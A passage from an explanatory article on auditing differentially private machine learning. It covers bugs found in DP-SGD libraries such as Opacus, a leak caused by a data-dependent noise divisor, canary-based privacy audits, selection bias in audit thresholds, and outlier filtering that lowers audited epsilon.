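3. Compare everything else. Since the noisy outputs are identical, any difference in the program's path or in its settings must come from the private data.
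4. Measure how far apart the inputs to each noise-adding function are. If the distance exceeds the stated sensitivity, the noise is too small.

For example, a function might count the records, double the count and add noise calibrated to a sensitivity of 1. Adding one record changes the doubled count by 2, and the test identifies which call to the noise function is wrong. The test needs only two short runs, whereas the audit by Tramèr and colleagues required training many models and did not show where the error was.

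Cebere and colleagues applied the test to 12 open-source libraries and found 13 privacy violations. Many were simple mistakes. One function in SmartNoise cleaned a copy of the data, then computed its result from the original. The MOSTLY AI engine could run two noisy computations on the same column, each with the full ε, and count the ε of only one. In Synthcity, one setting reduced the noise to zero. Most of the affected programs fit simple models or generate synthetic tables. Among the DP-SGD libraries, they found one violation in Opacus and none in JAX Privacy or TensorFlow Privacy. Because they stopped at the first error in each implementation, the counts can't be used to rank the libraries by quality.

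They also fed the libraries infinite values and NaN, the code for an undefined number. Any comparison with NaN returns "false", so a test for whether a value exceeds a limit lets it through. In DP-SGD, one such gradient could turn the whole noisy sum into NaN and reveal the record that caused it. Of the libraries they tested this way, only Google's handled all such inputs correctly.

A reported violation points to a real fault in the code, but a test that finds no violations covers only the datasets and program paths it ran. The developer also has to mark by hand which settings should stay the same, and could overlook the one that leaks information.

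### A divisor that depends on the data

The violation in Opacus concerns the divisor of the noisy sum in DP-SGD, which should be a constant. A program may instead divide by the actual batch size, or by an expected batch size Nq calculated from the number of private records N and the sampling rate q. Under add-or-remove adjacency, N differs by one between neighbouring datasets, so the scale of the noise after division depends on whether one record is present.

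With 1,000 records, adding one more shrinks the noise by only 0.1%. In a single parameter, nobody could notice this. But the change affects every parameter, so an attacker can measure the noise in all of them together, just as a developer would when testing the program. Let η be the relative change in the noise's standard deviation and d the number of parameters. The average privacy loss from one step, known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is

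(d/2) · [(1 + η)² − 1 − 2 ln(1 + η)] ≈ dη².

With d = 10⁸ and η = 1/1,000, the result is 100, which amounts to no privacy. The noise multiplier does not appear in the formula because the attacker is measuring the noise itself, so adding more noise cannot help.

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, analysed this leak and audited four published implementations. To keep the audits manageable, they tested a single step on datasets of four and five records, with 10,000 trials. All four implementations leaked more than the standard analysis allows. In tests on artificial data, the leakage grew with the number of parameters, as the formula predicts.

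For large datasets, they showed that the actual leakage can exceed the standard bound when every record is in every batch. Otherwise, they proved only that their own guarantee becomes weaker than the standard one. Random batches do little to hide the change in scale if the network has more parameters than the dataset has records. An attacker who knows all the records can compute their gradients and look only in directions perpendicular to all of them. No batch contributes anything in those directions, so the attacker sees only noise and can measure its scale.

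The size of the leak still depends on the dataset. For a run with 60,000 records, 1.5 million parameters, 200 steps, q = 0.005 and σ = 10, the formula gives a total average privacy loss of about 0.08, equivalent to μ ≈ 0.4. That is about 57 times the μ of 0.007 given by the central-limit formula. The stated guarantee is therefore wrong, although μ = 0.4 is still fairly strong privacy.

According to Wang and colleagues, with Poisson sampling, Opacus versions 0.12 and 0.13 divide by the actual batch size by default, versions 0.14 and 0.15 by Nq, and versions 1.0 to 1.5.4 by Nq rounded down. They write in their introduction that the rounding began in version 1.5, but their detailed list of versions and their test of version 1.0 support the earlier starting point.

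Rounding the divisor removes the effect of most changes in N but makes the remaining ones larger. At q = 0.005, the rounded divisor changes only once in every 200 records. Going from 140,199 to 140,200 records raises it from 700 to 701, so η is 1/700, compared with about 1/140,000 without rounding. For a model with 1.5 million parameters, the average privacy loss is then about 3 per step. The divisor leaks nothing if the dataset is not at such a boundary, but differential privacy must hold for every dataset size.

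The developer can fix this by setting the sampling rate and the divisor as constants and never recalculating them from the private data. Both datasets then have the same divisor, and Wang and colleagues' analysis confirms that the standard guarantee applies. The fix does not reduce accuracy, because a 0.1% error in the divisor has the same effect as a 0.1% error in the learning rate.

Changing the adjacency rule also works if the divisor is Nq, because replacing the removed record with an empty one leaves N unchanged. Cebere and colleagues also accept that a program may treat the dataset size as public under replace-one adjacency. A team that has already trained a model with a recent version of Opacus can therefore keep its ε by stating it as a zero-out guarantee. The change does not fully fix division by the actual batch size, because the scale of the noise would reveal how many records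 were in each batch, and Poisson accounting assumes that this number is secret.

The divisor problem is a fault in how programs choose a constant, not in DP-SGD itself. Cebere and colleagues recommend that libraries either ask the user for the dataset size or estimate it with noise and count the privacy loss of that estimate.

### From thousands of training runs to one

The first audits of DP-SGD measured the gap between its proven ε and the privacy loss an attacker could actually cause. In *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) let the attacker insert poisoned examples into the training data and query the finished model. Existing poisoning attacks relied on examples with very large gradients, which clipping makes harmless. Their attack used an image that shifts the model in a direction where it hardly varies from run to run, so even a small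 shift can be detected.

When one poisoned example had too little effect, the audit used k copies and divided the resulting lower bound on ε by k. The audit's lower bounds were about ten times as high as those from earlier attacks and within a factor of about ten of the proven ε.

An audit can give a misleadingly low result. In one extreme case, a standard poisoning attack on training with clipping but no noise gave a lower bound on ε of at most 0.11, even though no finite ε holds for such training. An auditor who knew only that number might have thought the training was almost perfectly private.

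Nasr and colleagues then tested increasingly powerful attackers, from one that saw only predictions to one that chose gradients and watched every step. Seeing all the intermediate models helped little more than seeing only the last one. The strongest attacker reached the proven limit, but only when it also designed the rest of the dataset, which left open whether the limit was tight for ordinary data.

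*Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) audited DP-SGD with just two training runs, one with a canary and one without. The attacker inserts a chosen gradient, the canary, and sees every noisy update. Each step gives a separate observation, so the two runs provide thousands of them. The measured ε came close to the proven ε on ordinary datasets too.

The method also uses the known shape of the trade-off function, whereas earlier audits assumed nothing about the mechanism. Suppose the attacker's two error rates are both at most 5%. The usual formula gives ε ≥ ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9. On a Gaussian trade-off curve, the same error rates require μ ≈ 3.3, which corresponds to ε ≈ 19 at δ = 10⁻⁵. An auditor can therefore test large values of ε with far fewer observations.

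An outside auditor rarely sees every update. In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) showed the attacker only the finished model's outputs but let the attacker choose the model's starting parameters. This is a fair test because the privacy proof holds for any starting parameters. At a proven ε of 10, they measured 7.21 on 1,000 MNIST images and 6.48 on the full dataset. The corresponding figures for CIFAR-10 were 6.95 and 4.96. Their method still typically needs hundreds of training runs with the canary and hundreds without it.

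Training a large model even twice may take too much compute. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) puts many canaries into a single run. The auditor tosses a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it, trains the model, and then guesses the results of the tosses. The auditor may skip uncertain cases and guess only for the canaries with the highest and lowest scores.

With δ = 0, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), or 73% at ε = 1. If the attacker makes 500 guesses and gets 400 right, ε is at least 1.2 with 95% confidence. Even 5,000 correct guesses out of 5,000 would establish only ε ≥ 7.4. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) shows that for some algorithms a one-run audit gives a bound below the true ε however many canaries it uses, because the canaries' effects on the shared model interfere with each other.

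### Choosing the best attack after seeing the results

Many auditors use the same runs to choose the threshold that gives the highest ε and to measure that ε, which invalidates the stated confidence level. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, measured the harm this does.

An audit with 95% confidence should report too high a bound at most 5% of the time. This was tested by simulating 10,000 audits of a Gaussian mechanism with a known μ. At μ = 2, the usual practice reported too high a bound in 1.8% of audits with 100 runs per dataset, 8.9% with 1,000 runs and 19.4% with 10,000. More runs made the problem worse because the bounds moved closer to the true value, so a small random error was enough to push them above it.

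Dorseuil and colleagues then repeated three well-known kinds of audit and calculated the bounds both ways. The last column shows the best result from several valid methods.

| Audit | Proven ε | Best threshold, uncorrected | Valid bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* | 1 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| | 8 | 6.83 | 5.38 |
| *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* | 1 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
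| | 8 | 3.57 | 3.1 |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro | 1 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| | 10 | 9.14 | 8.06 |

The correction is largest at small ε, where it reduces the first audit's bound almost to zero. At larger ε, the audits still show that attackers can get fairly close to the proven limit, but less close than the original method indicated. Part of the drop occurs because the valid methods are too conservative. In the simulations, they reported too high a bound in fewer than 0.5% of audits, well below the permitted 5%. The figures in the third column may therefore be closer to the true values than those in the fourth, but they do not have the confidence level that auditors claim for them.

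This distinction matters most when an audit is used to accuse someone of an error. If a program leaks exactly as much as its developer states, an uncorrected audit could wrongly report a violation in almost one case in five. The audit of backpropagation clipping avoids this problem because Tramèr and colleagues used separate models to choose the canary and the threshold.

Dorseuil and colleagues recommend splitting the scores five ways by default. The auditor chooses a threshold on one fifth of the scores, calculates the bound on the other four fifths, and repeats this for each fifth. Each of the five bounds has an error probability of 1%, so the auditor can report the highest with 95% confidence. Dorseuil and colleagues applied this to the attack by Jagielski and colleagues, who had already used separate data for the threshold, and it raised the bounds by up to 40%. The auditor has to choose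 the method beforehand, because trying several valid methods and reporting the highest bound brings the bias back.

### The gap between provable and auditable ε

*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) proposes making a lower audited ε a goal in itself, while keeping the proven ε unchanged.

The method filters out unusual examples during training. It scores each example using only that example and the current model, which is already private. Suppose the filter drops the ten highest-scoring examples. If Alice's example is added to the data and ranks in the top ten, the example that was previously tenth returns to training. Otherwise, her example joins the training data. In both cases, adding her example changes the filtered dataset by one record, so the standard DP-SGD proof still applies.

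With the filter, a wide range of audits that planted an example in the data and tested only the finished model found an ε close to zero. Accuracy hardly fell. The filter still reduced the measured leakage when Modi and colleagues designed canaries specifically to get past it.

These results are harder to interpret than an ordinary low audit result. Auditors use mislabelled or strange images as canaries because they leave the clearest trace, but the filter is built to remove such images. The audit may then show little leakage because the canary had little influence on the model, which is weaker evidence of privacy for the people whose records stayed in. Modi and colleagues tested whether the filter exposed other examples instead, and found none as exposed as a canary is under plain DP-SGD. They state that the audited ε is not a formal guarantee, so a developer who uses the filter still has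 to report the proven ε.

The filter can also remove people who are merely unusual. Modi and colleagues found that the effect on minority groups was mild if the groups were large enough or the filter dropped few examples. But for a small group, the filter could worsen the accuracy loss that clipping already causes.
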